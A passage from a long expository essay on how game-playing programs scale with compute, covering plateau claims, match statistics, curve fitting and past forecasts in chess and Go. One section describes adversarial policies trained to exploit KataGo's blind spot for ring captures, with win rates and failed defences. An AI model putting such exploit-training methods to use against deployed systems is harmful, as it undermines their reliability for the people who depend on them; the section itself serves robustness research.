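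They also proved that pathology can occur even if the program evaluates every position perfectly. Deep in the tree, good and bad first moves lead to nearly the same proportion of won positions, so a search that explores too evenly averages away the difference. But the theorem requires an exploration constant C of at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for a search of N nodes. For 100 nodes, that is about 330, while the usual first guess is 1.4. In experiments they found pathology at much lower values, but they left open whether it occurs in real applications. MoGo's worsening choices in the capturing race look similar, but they came from a single position, and biased playouts may explain them.

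### Weaknesses that ratings miss

A program may also keep gaining rating points while a serious weakness remains. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program only to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

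The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically puts its own winning chances above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 nodes | 1,000 | 97% |
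| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 nodes, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million nodes take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. From 4,096 to 10 million nodes, KataGo gained about 40 Elo points against this opponent with each doubling. At that rate it would need about four more doublings to win half its games, but nobody has tested this, and 50 games are too few to measure the trend well.

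The adversary is not a good Go player, and amateurs beat it easily. This creates a cycle, since KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the program that beats KataGo. Go may be mostly free of cycles among players who are trying to play well, as Bertrand and colleagues describe it, but not once somebody trains an opponent to exploit one program's weakness. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

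KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost almost every game, but after further training it won 47 percent against a defended network searching 4,096 nodes. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new adversary against a later version of KataGo, from May 2024. The new adversary won 56 percent of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 nodes per move.

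They also tried other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the latest KataGo. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute, won 81 percent of games against it at 512 nodes. That attack also used a ring, in a slightly different shape. Replacing KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer did not help either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that none of them creates. If they are right, the weakness is a limit of the method, though nobody has yet shown which method would remove it.

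A weakness that no opponent in the rating pool exploits does not lower a program's rating. KataGo could gain hundreds of rating points in self-play and still lose to a program that amateurs can beat. For the same reason, if KataGo's self-play rating stopped rising, that would not show that it had reached perfect play.

Exact solvers provide firmer evidence on small problems because they prove that a move works against every possible reply. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems solved this way, each about whether a group of stones can survive. It cites the attacks on KataGo and the trouble that the superhuman program ELF OpenGo had with *ladders*, a pattern of repeated threats to capture that beginners learn.

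## Telling a demonstrated plateau from an untested one

Programmers in checkers, Go and chess have all reported that a program had nearly stopped gaining from extra compute. Some of them had measured this, while others had guessed it from the shape of a curve. A few questions usually settle which:

- Did anybody measure strength beyond the bend in the curve?
- Did they play enough games to rule out a gain that would matter?
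- Could the measure of strength have kept rising?
- Could the network's size, training data, settings or opponents have caused the flattening?
- Did the flat curve predict results that played no part in fitting it?
- Is there independent evidence of a ceiling, such as an opponent known to play perfectly?

By definition, a demonstrated plateau requires enough games and measurements past the bend in the curve. The other questions help show whether a flat curve reflects the game, the program or the measurement method, and how likely the curve is to stay flat.

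### How many games it takes

A match score is only an estimate of what a player would score over an unlimited number of games. Heinz uses a standard formula for the uncertainty. If a player scores a fraction w of the points in n games, the 95 percent range for the true scoring rate is

w ± 1.96 × √(w × (1 − w) / n)

Belle searching five plies beat Belle searching four by 14½ to 5½, so w was 0.725 and n was 20. The square root is 0.10, so the range is 0.53 to 0.92, which corresponds to a gain of about 20 to 425 Elo points.

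Fritz 6 played far more games. In its last match, the 12-ply copy scored 61.9 percent against the 11-ply copy over 1,050 games, which puts the gain from the twelfth ply between 63 and 106 rating points. In its first match, which pitted six plies against five, the gain was between 146 and 173 points. The gain at 12 plies was smaller but still well above zero, so Fritz had diminishing returns at that depth but no plateau.

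Heinz's formula treats two draws as a win and a loss, which exaggerates the scatter of the results when draws are common. A more accurate version replaces w × (1 − w) with

share of wins + (share of draws) / 4 − w²

For Fritz's last match, this gives 0.357 + 0.131 − 0.383 = 0.105 instead of 0.236, and the range narrows to 70–99 points.

No match can show that a doubling of compute adds exactly nothing, because the true gain could always be too small to notice. A match can only rule out gains above some size, which the tester has to choose. Take 10 Elo points, which corresponds to a score of 51.4 percent. If the match ends level, the top of its 95 percent range must stay below 51.4 percent. That takes

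n = (1.96 × σ / 0.0144)²

games, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. It is 0.5 if there are no draws and about 0.35 if half the games are draws. The number of games rises steeply as the gain gets smaller:

| Gain to rule out | No draws | Half draws | Four-fifths draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Elo | 1,200 games | 600 | 230 |
| 10 Elo | 4,600 | 2,300 | 930 |
| 5 Elo | 18,600 | 9,300 | 3,700 |

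Even this many games may be too few, because equally strong copies rarely finish exactly level. If the copy with more compute finishes slightly ahead, the range will extend past the limit. A tester needs about twice as many games for a four-in-five chance of ruling out the gain.

Few published curves meet this standard at their upper end, where games take longest and testers therefore play the fewest. The 2021 series for Stockfish 8 ended with a gain of 14 points from 100 games. The true gain could be anywhere from −55 to 84 points if there were no draws, but draws were probably common. Blass, in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, quotes a match in which a copy of Stockfish searching 102 million nodes per move won 11 games, lost 3 and drew 86 against a copy searching half as many. That is a gain of 28 points, with a range of 3 to 53, and Blass thought the match needed more games.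 With the same share of draws, the range for Stockfish 8 would be −11 to 40 points.

*Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* has the same weakness, despite including more than 110,000 games. Most of them used fewer than 500,000 nodes per move. Only a few hundred used 256 million, where Stockfish 13's curve "almost flattens out". A 300-game match has a margin of error of about 18 Elo points either way, even if four games in five are draws. The other program, Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero), is an open project modelled on AlphaZero. Its curve seemed to flatten above 10,000 nodes, but the tester's hardware could not go beyond 100,000.

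An earlier forum post about Leela went further, claiming that the program had reached its limit. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, put the gain above 400,000 nodes at 1 to 7 points per doubling. Distinguishing a gain of 4 points from zero takes about 5,800 games, again assuming that four-fifths are draws. The claim also concerned only one network, so it described at most a method limit.

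### Ruling out other causes

Even a curve based on enough games may be flat because of how performance is measured, such as by a win rate close to 100 percent or an uneven game score. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) handles uneven scores by simulating two-player games between the trained agents and using them to give each agent an Elo rating.

Poor training settings can also hide progress. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small language models of several sizes and tried many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. When they used only 4 or 16 combinations per size, they found no regular improvement with size. With 256, the smaller models' results accurately predicted those of larger ones. Small models were especially sensitive to their settings, so small experiments need the most careful tuning.

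The surest way to test a suspected cause of a plateau is to change it. Jones did this in Hex, where larger networks passed the level at which smaller ones had stopped. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a case where nobody has yet done this. An AlphaZero-style program trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors and reached a rating of 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, or 1,658 with no search. Its progress had levelled off, and its developers expected only modest gains from longer training. They suspect the training recipe is the cause, and want to try larger networks, deeper search during self-play and less reuse of old games.

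Testers should also check a flat self-play rating against other opponents, which may expose a weakness like KataGo's.

### Estimating a ceiling from a curve

A supposed plateau beyond the last measurement usually comes from a fitted curve, and the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. For example, Houdini 3's gain per doubling fell from 303 points at the first doubling to 79 at the eleventh.

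Suppose each gain is a fixed percentage smaller than the last. Going from 303 to 79 in ten steps takes a fall of 12.6 percent per step, so each gain is 0.874 times the one before. All the gains still to come then add up to

79 × 0.874 / (1 − 0.874) ≈ 550 points

If the gain instead falls by a constant 22.4 points per doubling, the next gains would be 57, 34 and 12 points, and then nothing, for a total of about 100.

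Laskos, who ran the Houdini matches, offered a different rule of thumb in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*. Each doubling gains about 18,100 / (ln N)² points, where N is the number of nodes per move. With N taken as the weaker copy's node count, the rule comes within about 17 points of every measured gain and implies that further doublings would add about 1,750 points in total. From the seventh doubling on, Houdini's gains are also within 13 points of 970 divided by the number of doublings, a series that declines more slowly and whose sum has no limit.

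| How the gain shrinks | Points still to come after the eleventh doubling |
|---|---|
| By 22.4 points each time | about 100 |
| By 12.6 percent each time | about 550 |
| As 18,100 / (ln N)² | about 1,750 |
| As 970 / number of doublings | no limit |

These rules do not fit equally well. The straight-line fall overestimates the sixth gain by 35 points, and the last rule fits the first six gains badly. But a forecaster could defend any of the other three as a description of the later doublings. One of them puts the ceiling 550 points away, another puts it 1,750 points away, and the third implies no ceiling.

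Laskos used a more elaborate formula to estimate that a perfect program would be rated 4877 on the CCRL list. He then played a twelfth doubling, which added 78 points over 1,000 games, and the estimate moved only to 4870. This stability is weak support for the estimate, because most of the remaining points in his formula come from doublings far beyond the twelfth. Another forum member, Ajedrecista, added up the gains from Laskos's rule of thumb and got a ceiling between 4541 and 4593, about 300 points lower, although both formulas describe the same matches. JuLieN quotes a still lower asymptote, 4209.7.

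Komodo's results also fit two different curves. Eight doublings of its thinking time added 766 points. In *Doubling of time control*, Ajedrecista fitted an S-shaped curve to these results and got a ceiling of 863 points, 97 higher. But the results also fit a curve in which each doubling adds about 14 percent less than the one before, which would leave about 320 points to come. For the next doubling, the S-shaped curve predicts a gain of 33 points and the other curve predicts 44. Each match had 3,000 games, enough to measure such a gain to within about 6 points if four-fifths were draws, so one more match would have had a good chance of favouring one curve over the other.

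### Testing a curve on new results

A better test of a curve is to fit it to some of the results and see how well it predicts the rest. Suppose Laskos had stopped after six doublings, when Houdini's gain had fallen from 303 points to 156. Three curves that pass through those two gains make very different predictions:

| Curve through the first and sixth gains | Next five gains combined | Twelfth gain |
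|---|---|---|
| Falls by 29.4 points each time | 339 | 0 |
| Falls by 12.4 percent each time | 533 | 70 |
| 1,608 / (number of doublings + 4.3) | 611 | 99 |
| *Measured* | *557* | *78* |

The curve in which gains fall by a steady percentage predicted a total within 5 percent of the measured one. The curve in which they fall in a straight line predicted that Houdini would stop improving by the twelfth doubling, but the 95 percent range for the gain from that doubling is 65 to 90 points. The third curve, which never reaches a limit, predicted too much, including a gain of 99 points from the twelfth doubling, which is also outside the range.

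The later matches therefore count against an early plateau and against one version of unlimited growth. They support a steady percentage fall in the gain from each doubling over six further doublings, or a 64-fold increase in compute. They do not establish the ceiling of about 550 points beyond the eleventh doubling, because most of those points come from doublings that nobody has tested. Small errors in the rate also change that ceiling a lot. A fall of 11 percent per doubling leaves about 640 points, and a fall of 14 percent leaves about 485. The curve's fit is also a weaker test than a forecast published in advance, because anyone who chooses the curve now already knows all twelve results.

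Past gains can also lead us to expect too much progress. Blass was surprised to find that Stockfish's gains from doubling its nodes grew at first, from 40 points when starting at 100 nodes to 286 when starting at 3,125, before they began to shrink. A curve fitted to the early gains would have predicted faster and faster progress. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for neural networks whose curve can bend any number of times. The formula predicted held-out results more accurately than simpler ones did. If curves can bend repeatedly, a flat stretch may be followed by another rise.

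Several studies from 2026 suggest that ceilings are especially hard to estimate before a curve has bent. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (Rovai, 2026) studied small programs that search for new equations and add the valid ones to a growing collection. In all five long runs, a curve that levels off was the best fit to the collection's size over the full 500 rounds. But when fitted to only the first 100 rounds, that curve predicted the remaining 400 worse than a power law with no limit in all five runs, with errors about 2 to 22 times as large. This is probably because growth had not yet levelled off by round 100, so the fit put the bend too early.

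Rovai repeated the test on two real libraries of computer-checked mathematics. The results show that a levelling-off curve forecasts well only when growth is near a ceiling. For mathlib4, whose growth had visibly slowed, the levelling-off curve predicted the number of new files about seven times more accurately than the power law. For an older library, Mathematical Components, the power law's predictions were about 67 times more accurate.

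Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, also found that the evidence for a plateau depends on how far the curve has bent. They trained language models to choose the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning, and gradually increased the number of steps a model had to look ahead. They then fitted two curves, a power law and a curve with a ceiling, to the first 70 percent of each model's progress and used them to predict the rest. Pythia-1.4B reached 75 steps, or 91 percent of its fitted ceiling of 82, and the curve with a ceiling predicted its later progress 24 times more accurately than the power law. The larger Pythia-2.8B had reached only 57 percent of its fitted ceiling of 235. That ceiling could be anywhere from 175 to 315, and in a stricter test the two curves predicted equally well.

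These ceilings are also method limits. They changed with the model's size and earlier training. For another model, Qwen3-0.6B, the ceiling was about 324 steps when training started from a trained network and about 120 when it started from random parameters.

Sampling error makes early estimates of a performance limit worse. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same formula to independent sets of 128 runs and found that the curves agreed near the data, but their estimated limits varied widely. They consider such estimates unreliable until the curve begins to level off. This uncertainty affected their comparison of two network designs, in which one eventually won if each had its own limit, but the other stayed ahead if they assumed a shared limit.

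A single set of results can support very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that fitted four published sets of language-model results at least as well as the standard procedure's curve did. They extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute needed to reach a given performance then differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Part of the spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of forecasts from near-best fits instead of a single curve.

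*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) similarly advises forecasters to hold back some of the measured scales as a test, repeat runs with different random starts, and check whether the errors show a trend. Uncertainty about the slope alone widens a forecast by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute beyond the data.

### Independent evidence of a ceiling

Comparing programs against a player known to be perfect, such as MoHex on small Hex boards, removes much of this difficulty, because forecasters don't have to infer the ceiling on playing strength from the curve. No chess player is known to be perfect over full games, so this comparison isn't available in chess.

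People have looked for signs of a plateau, such as a rising share of draws. Laskos relied on this sign when he estimated that Komodo would stop gaining at a rating of 3700 to 3800. In November 2020 another participant in the thread pointed out that Stockfish 12, on eight processors, had already reached about 3700 and lost only 13 of 1,390 fast games. In reply, Laskos withdrew his general claims about gains per doubling and the rating of a perfect program, saying he now thought both depended on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws.

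He also gave a reason why perfect play, the game ceiling in chess, may not have a single rating. A program could look up the exact result of every position and pick any move that keeps it. It would never lose a drawn position, but it would set no traps either, so it might draw with weak opponents that an imperfect program would beat. In a pool of imperfect players, it could end up rated below some of them. Another perfect program might trick its opponents so well that it won nearly every game, and its rating would have no clear upper bound.

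### Claims of continued growth

A prediction that gains will continue is also a claim about untested amounts of compute, so it needs the same kind of evidence as a prediction of a plateau. A short match can hide a slowdown as easily as suggest one. Zugzwang's apparently steady gains averaged 109 Elo points per doubling, but a result of that size over 50 games is compatible, ignoring draws, with a true gain of anywhere from 14 to 224 points.

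The choice of formula can build in growth as well as a ceiling. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* describes Elo as a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Such a line has no upper limit, so a good fit can't show whether Elo levels off at higher compute. In Hex, a straight line through the rising part of Jones's frontier would predict another 500 Elo points from ten times the compute needed for perfect play, even though perfect play can't be improved.

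The reverse mistake is to conclude that progress is about to stop because a curve with a ceiling fits the data well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled human if the model completes it half the time. METR had found that this horizon grew exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Its squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, and the S-curve's growth began to slow on 6 June 2025.

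The comparison favoured the S-shaped curve because Ge and colleagues had fitted it by minimising the error used in the comparison, whereas METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues also fitted their curve to all the data, leaving none to test it. They acknowledged this, and wrote that the data alone could not rule out either curve. They aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, and the ambiguity of the data supports that narrower claim.

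The plateau did not arrive. An S-shaped curve of this kind is at half its final height when its growth begins to slow. Since the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, the curve implied a ceiling of a few hours. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had switched to new, harder tasks, but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The new results refute that ceiling, though they do not show how long the growth will last.

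### Grading the evidence

Most plateaus reported in games count as untested under these tests. The demonstrated ones come mainly from small games with a perfect opponent, or from fixed networks tested well past the point where they stopped improving. Shrinking gains are often called plateaus even when they are still large. For instance, *How difficult is the GVG-AI competition?* describes performance in Go experiments as reaching a plateau, but MoGo's last measured doubling on the full-size board added 60 points.

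| Case | Evidence at the end of the curve | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, best networks on boards up to 9×9 | Level with a perfect player, to within about 60 points | Demonstrated plateau; game ceiling |
| Connect Four, best networks | Within ten points of an exact solver | Demonstrated plateau; game ceiling |
| Hex, single networks | Stopped improving; larger networks went further | Demonstrated plateau; method limit |
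| MuZero on Atari games | Score stayed level in much longer searches | Demonstrated plateau for those networks; cause uncertain |
| Fritz 6, 12 plies | Last ply added 63 to 106 points | Diminishing returns, no plateau |
| Houdini 3, 8 million nodes | Last doubling added 65 to 90 points | Diminishing returns; ceiling untested |
| MoGo, full-size Go board | Last doubling added about 60 points | Diminishing returns, no plateau |
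| Belle, 9 plies | 20 games per match | Untested plateau |
| Chinook, deeper search | 40 games per match | Untested plateau |
| Stockfish 8, longest thinking time | 14 points from 100 games | Untested plateau |
| Stockfish 11, 128 threads | Machine had only 64 cores | Not a fair test |
| Lc0 in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* | Tests stopped at 100,000 nodes | Untested plateau |
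| Fuego | Ceiling came from a fitted curve | Untested plateau |
| NetHack, imitation learning | Ceiling came from a fitted curve | Untested plateau |
| Time horizons in Ge and colleagues | Ceiling came from a fitted curve | Untested plateau, since exceeded |

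## How forecasts from computing power have turned out

Forecasters have been extending these curves beyond their data for decades, and many of the dates they gave have passed. In October 1990, Hsu and colleagues, the builders of Deep Thought, made one of the most precise forecasts. Their machine examined 750,000 positions a second, and they were designing a successor that would examine a billion. They wrote that the new machine would have a rating of 3400 if the observed relation between speed and strength held. That was about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above world champion Garry Kasparov's highest rating.

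### The 3400 forecast

The figure follows from the rules of thumb of six times the work and about 200 points for each extra ply. Going from 750,000 positions a second to a billion is a 1,333-fold increase in speed, which buys

ln 1,333 / ln 6 ≈ 4.0 plies

or about 800 points. Deep Thought's recent results had been worth a little over 2600, so its successor would reach 3400.

Deep Blue, the machine IBM eventually fielded, was slower than that. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives the 1997 version a theoretical peak of about a billion positions a second and a sustained speed of 200 million. At 200 million, it was 267 times as fast as Deep Thought, which adds 3.1 plies, or about 620 points. Deep Blue's rating under the rules of thumb would therefore be about 3220, roughly 320 points above Kasparov's record.

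A player with a rating lead of 320 points should score 86 percent, or a little over five points in six games. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½, a score of 58 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 58 points. Slower hardware accounts for about 180 points of the shortfall from the original forecast of 500, and about 260 remain unexplained.

The team also expected a win too early. Counting other planned improvements, they thought their machine might beat the champion "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov told them that a machine searching a billion positions a second might defeat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He later lost to a machine with a fifth of that speed, though the team had overestimated how large the machine's lead would be.

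### What six games can show

If Deep Blue had been 320 points stronger than Kasparov, it would have scored 3½ or less in only about 3 percent of six-game matches, so the result is evidence against a lead that large. But two wins, one loss and three draws are consistent with Deep Blue being anywhere from 140 points weaker than Kasparov to about 310 points stronger, and the formula for that range is rough for so few games. An earlier version had lost to him by 4 to 2 in 1996.

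Few games are available to test the forecast. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan estimates that all the notable matches between humans and computers at standard time limits, over 40 years, add up to a few hundred games at most, with no more than a dozen for any major version of a machine. He tried to get around this by rating moves instead of results. His method uses the program Rybka 3 to analyse each position, then compares a player's choices with those of humans of known rating. For the 1997 match, it gives Deep Blue 2850 and Kasparov 2585. That 265-point lead is consistent with the forecast, but the method also gives Deep Blue a 305-point lead in the match it lost. The margins of error are about 200 points for each of Deep Blue's ratings and about 250 for each of Kasparov's, and Regan warns that the method really measures similarity to Rybka.

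Even a precise result would not have shown why Deep Blue fell short. Self-play matches had seemed to confirm the figure of 200 points per ply, but self-play can exaggerate gains. hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, compared two measures of the improvement from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13. It was 631 points in the project's own tests, which pit versions of Stockfish against each other, and 379 on an independent list of many programs. The same comparison for Stockfish 18 shows no inflation, so the effect varies. If Deep Blue's gain from speed shrank in the same proportion as Stockfish 13's gain, its predicted lead over Kasparov would fall from 320 points to about 75.

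Diminishing returns could explain the shortfall just as well. Fritz 6 gained 112, 101 and 84 points from its tenth, eleventh and twelfth plies. If Deep Blue's three extra plies had added the same number of points, it would have been about level with Kasparov. This is only an illustration, because the two programs searched differently. But either effect is large enough to account for the missing points, and the match result doesn't show how much each contributed.

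Human opponents also learn between games, unlike a copy of the program. Hsu gives the example of David Levy, an International Master who beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984 by exploiting typical computer weaknesses, although the two were of comparable strength. In 1996 Kasparov was level with Deep Blue after four games, then found its weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* calls Deep Thought a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches, where an opponent has time to study it.

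For the rematch, the team put chess knowledge ahead of speed. They could have made the machine two to four times faster with more work on the software, but they spent the time improving how it evaluated positions, which they also adjusted between games. The 3400 forecast was based on gains from speed alone. Deep Blue fell short of it despite having both the speed and better chess knowledge.

Hans Berliner, who built Hitech, had made the opposite forecast in 1990. After extensive self-play experiments, he and his colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not lead to championship-level play "in any foreseeable time". Regan judges that Deep Blue fell between the two projections. Deep Blue was not a clean test of either forecast, because both predicted the effect of extra speed alone and its builders had also made other changes.

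### Other forecasts for chess

Forecasts that did not use a compute curve have been both too early and too late. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. He won the bet by beating Chess 4.7, which scored 1½ points out of 6, but he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in 1989. In January 1988 Kasparov answered "No way" when a reporter asked whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. Deep Thought defeated one ten months later.

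Even after Deep Blue's victory, a programming blogger agreed in a 2006 post, *Chess*, with an analyst who saw no evidence that the top computers would pull away from the top grandmasters. Three years later, a mobile phone running Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament with a performance rating of 2898. The blogger conceded the point in *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*, adding that the phone examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed.

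Ken Thompson's estimate came out much better. In his 2005 interview he recalled some "really fake-y" calculations from the early 1980s suggesting that a program searching 12 or 13 plies would be a contender for the world title. Deep Blue's basic search reached about 12. Thompson put Belle at about 2300 with 8 plies, so a constant gain of 200 points per ply would have reached Kasparov's 2900 at 11 plies. His higher figure implies a gain of only 120 to 150 points per ply, which suggests that he allowed for some flattening. However, he recalled the estimate eight years after Deep Blue's victory. Deep Blue also followed forcing lines to about 40 plies, so its 12 plies were worth more than 12 of Belle's.

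The longest of these curves is in *Robot*, where the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) shows computer chess ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences a machine could explore grew ten-millionfold. That is about 23 doublings at 82 points each, close to the other rules of thumb. Moravec credits some of the rise to a handful of good ideas and to libraries of openings and endings, as well as to speed. As Regan points out, the points lie close to a straight line up to Deep Thought II, a later version of Deep Thought. Deep Blue, the only machine that tests the extrapolation of that line to 3400, falls well below it, even though the earlier fit seems to justify the extrapolation.

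Some forecasts are too vague to score. In the forum thread *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, Laskos bet a bottle of champagne that doubling the thinking time would add 50 points in August 2017, down from his estimate of about 70 when he wrote. Measurements of Komodo 9.3 in 2016 showed gains ranging from 144 points at the shortest thinking time to about 50 at the longest. The bet did not specify a thinking time, a program or an opening book, and any of these could decide who won.

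### The right date for Go, with the wrong method

Ten years after Deep Blue's victory, Hsu applied the same reasoning to Go, forecasting in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that brute-force search could produce a machine of world-champion level within ten years. He saw two obstacles. A typical position offers about 200 moves, which makes the search tree enormous. A program also cannot score a position by counting stones, because it first has to work out which stones can survive.

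Hsu proposed *null-move pruning* for the first problem. The program simulates giving up its turn, so the opponent moves twice in a row. If the program is still well ahead after a shallower search, it stops examining that line. Hsu estimated that combining this with alpha-beta would cut the effective number of moves per ply to about the fourth root of 200, or 3.8. A 12-ply search would then end in 200³, or 8 million, positions, compared with about 4 billion, by his count, for a chess search of the same depth using alpha-beta alone.

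For the second problem he proposed extra search at every end position to determine which groups of stones lived. He guessed that each of these searches might take between 1,000 and a million nodes if the program stored and reused the outcomes of local fights. He expected faster hardware to supply the extra computation. A single new chip would be over 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. Combining 480 of them would give another factor of 100, and ten years of progress in chip-making another 100, making the machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

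AlphaGo beat a professional player 5–0 in October 2015, which Google describes as a first for a computer program, and beat Lee Sedol five months later. Hsu was therefore right about the date, with more than a year to spare, but wrong about the method, because AlphaGo relied on neural networks and Monte Carlo tree search.

Hsu came much closer on the date than the experts who still expected a ten-year wait when AlphaGo appeared. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, recall that the astrophysicist Piet Hut suggested in 1997 that computers might take a hundred years to beat humans at Go. In January 2016, Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) still said that brute-force methods "don't have a chance in Go". A critic of Hsu's article had said much the same in *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, arguing that deciding which stones survive is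 as hard as the original problem. The critic doubted that even a ten-billion-fold gain would be enough and thought Monte Carlo search was more promising.

A forecast like Hsu's should be judged separately on its date and its reasoning. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol using a different method, so nobody found out whether a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue would have beaten him. The correct date therefore gives little reason to trust the same calculation for another game. It does fit the looser claim that machines would beat the best Go players once programmers had far more computing power, since training AlphaGo's networks took a great deal of it.

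### Separating hardware from better methods

A *hardware overhang* exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has written a program that uses them well. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke estimated its size in chess by playing Stockfish 8 against slower versions of itself and against older programs, in 10,000 simulated matches. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's rating of 2850 at about 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz Intel 486 processor, sold from 1994, can execute 70 million per second. A desktop computer running this 2016 program could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before IBM did it with 480 custom chips. At its largest, the overhang was a little over ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

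The estimate has several weak points. The program had the same amount of memory in every test, which may be more than a very old machine had, and matching processors to calendar years introduced errors of up to two years. A bigger problem is that, as Regan notes, programmers now set the weights in evaluation functions by massive testing, which requires modern computers. Someone in 1994 could perhaps have run Stockfish 8 but would have had great difficulty developing it. The overhang was also smaller for neural networks. Leela needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000, and an old machine may be unable to run a large network at all.

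The opposite experiment puts an old program on a new computer. Between the releases of Stockfish 3 in 2013 and Stockfish 13 in 2021, a good home processor became about eight times as fast. In hippke's tests, eight times as much compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. That is half of the improvement between the two versions by the independent list, but only 30 percent by the project's own tests. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13.

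Over a longer period, hardware seemed to matter less. hippke ran Rebel 6, a program from the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern server. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which gave it a rating of 2689, 941 points below Stockfish. Its rating on a 90 MHz Pentium had been 2415, so it gained 274 points from 200 times as much compute. Hardware therefore accounted for 23 percent of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the server.

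That share depends on which program gets the faster machine. hippke also found that Stockfish 13 with 20,000 nodes per move was about equal to Rebel with 16 million. The Pentium allowed about 90,000 nodes per move, a little over two doublings more, and at Houdini's rate of gain in that range these would add about 400 points. This fills in the missing case:

| Machine | Rebel 6 | Stockfish 13 |
|---|---|---|
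| 90 MHz Pentium | 2415 | about 3090 (estimate) |
| Modern server | 2689 | 3630 |

The faster machine adds 274 points to Rebel but about 540 to Stockfish, so the hardware's share is 23 percent by one route and about 45 percent by the other. Neither is more correct. (The ratings also come from lists of different eras with different anchors, so the total gap is itself uncertain.)

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, distinguished three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software that suits bigger computers. Programmers design a new program for the machines of its day, and some of its ideas help only with a lot of compute. Christiano therefore proposed measuring the improvement twice, once at the old level of play and once at the new one, and offered a prize of up to $10,000 for the experiment.

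The two causes are even harder to separate in Go. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, running on one processor core with a single playout per move, held a rank of 5 dan on a public server, which older programs could not reach even on large clusters. Although this comparison suggests that the improvement came entirely from better methods, the commenter attributed it mainly to hardware, because the ideas were fairly old and only new chips made it practical to train such networks.

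Broader surveys attribute more of the progress to hardware. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades, and that Go programs gained about one handicap stone a year over three decades. Hardware could account for roughly half the progress in both games, though Grace calls the chess estimates "very noisy". She also warns of a selection effect, since people are more likely to report on problems where progress has been unusually fast.

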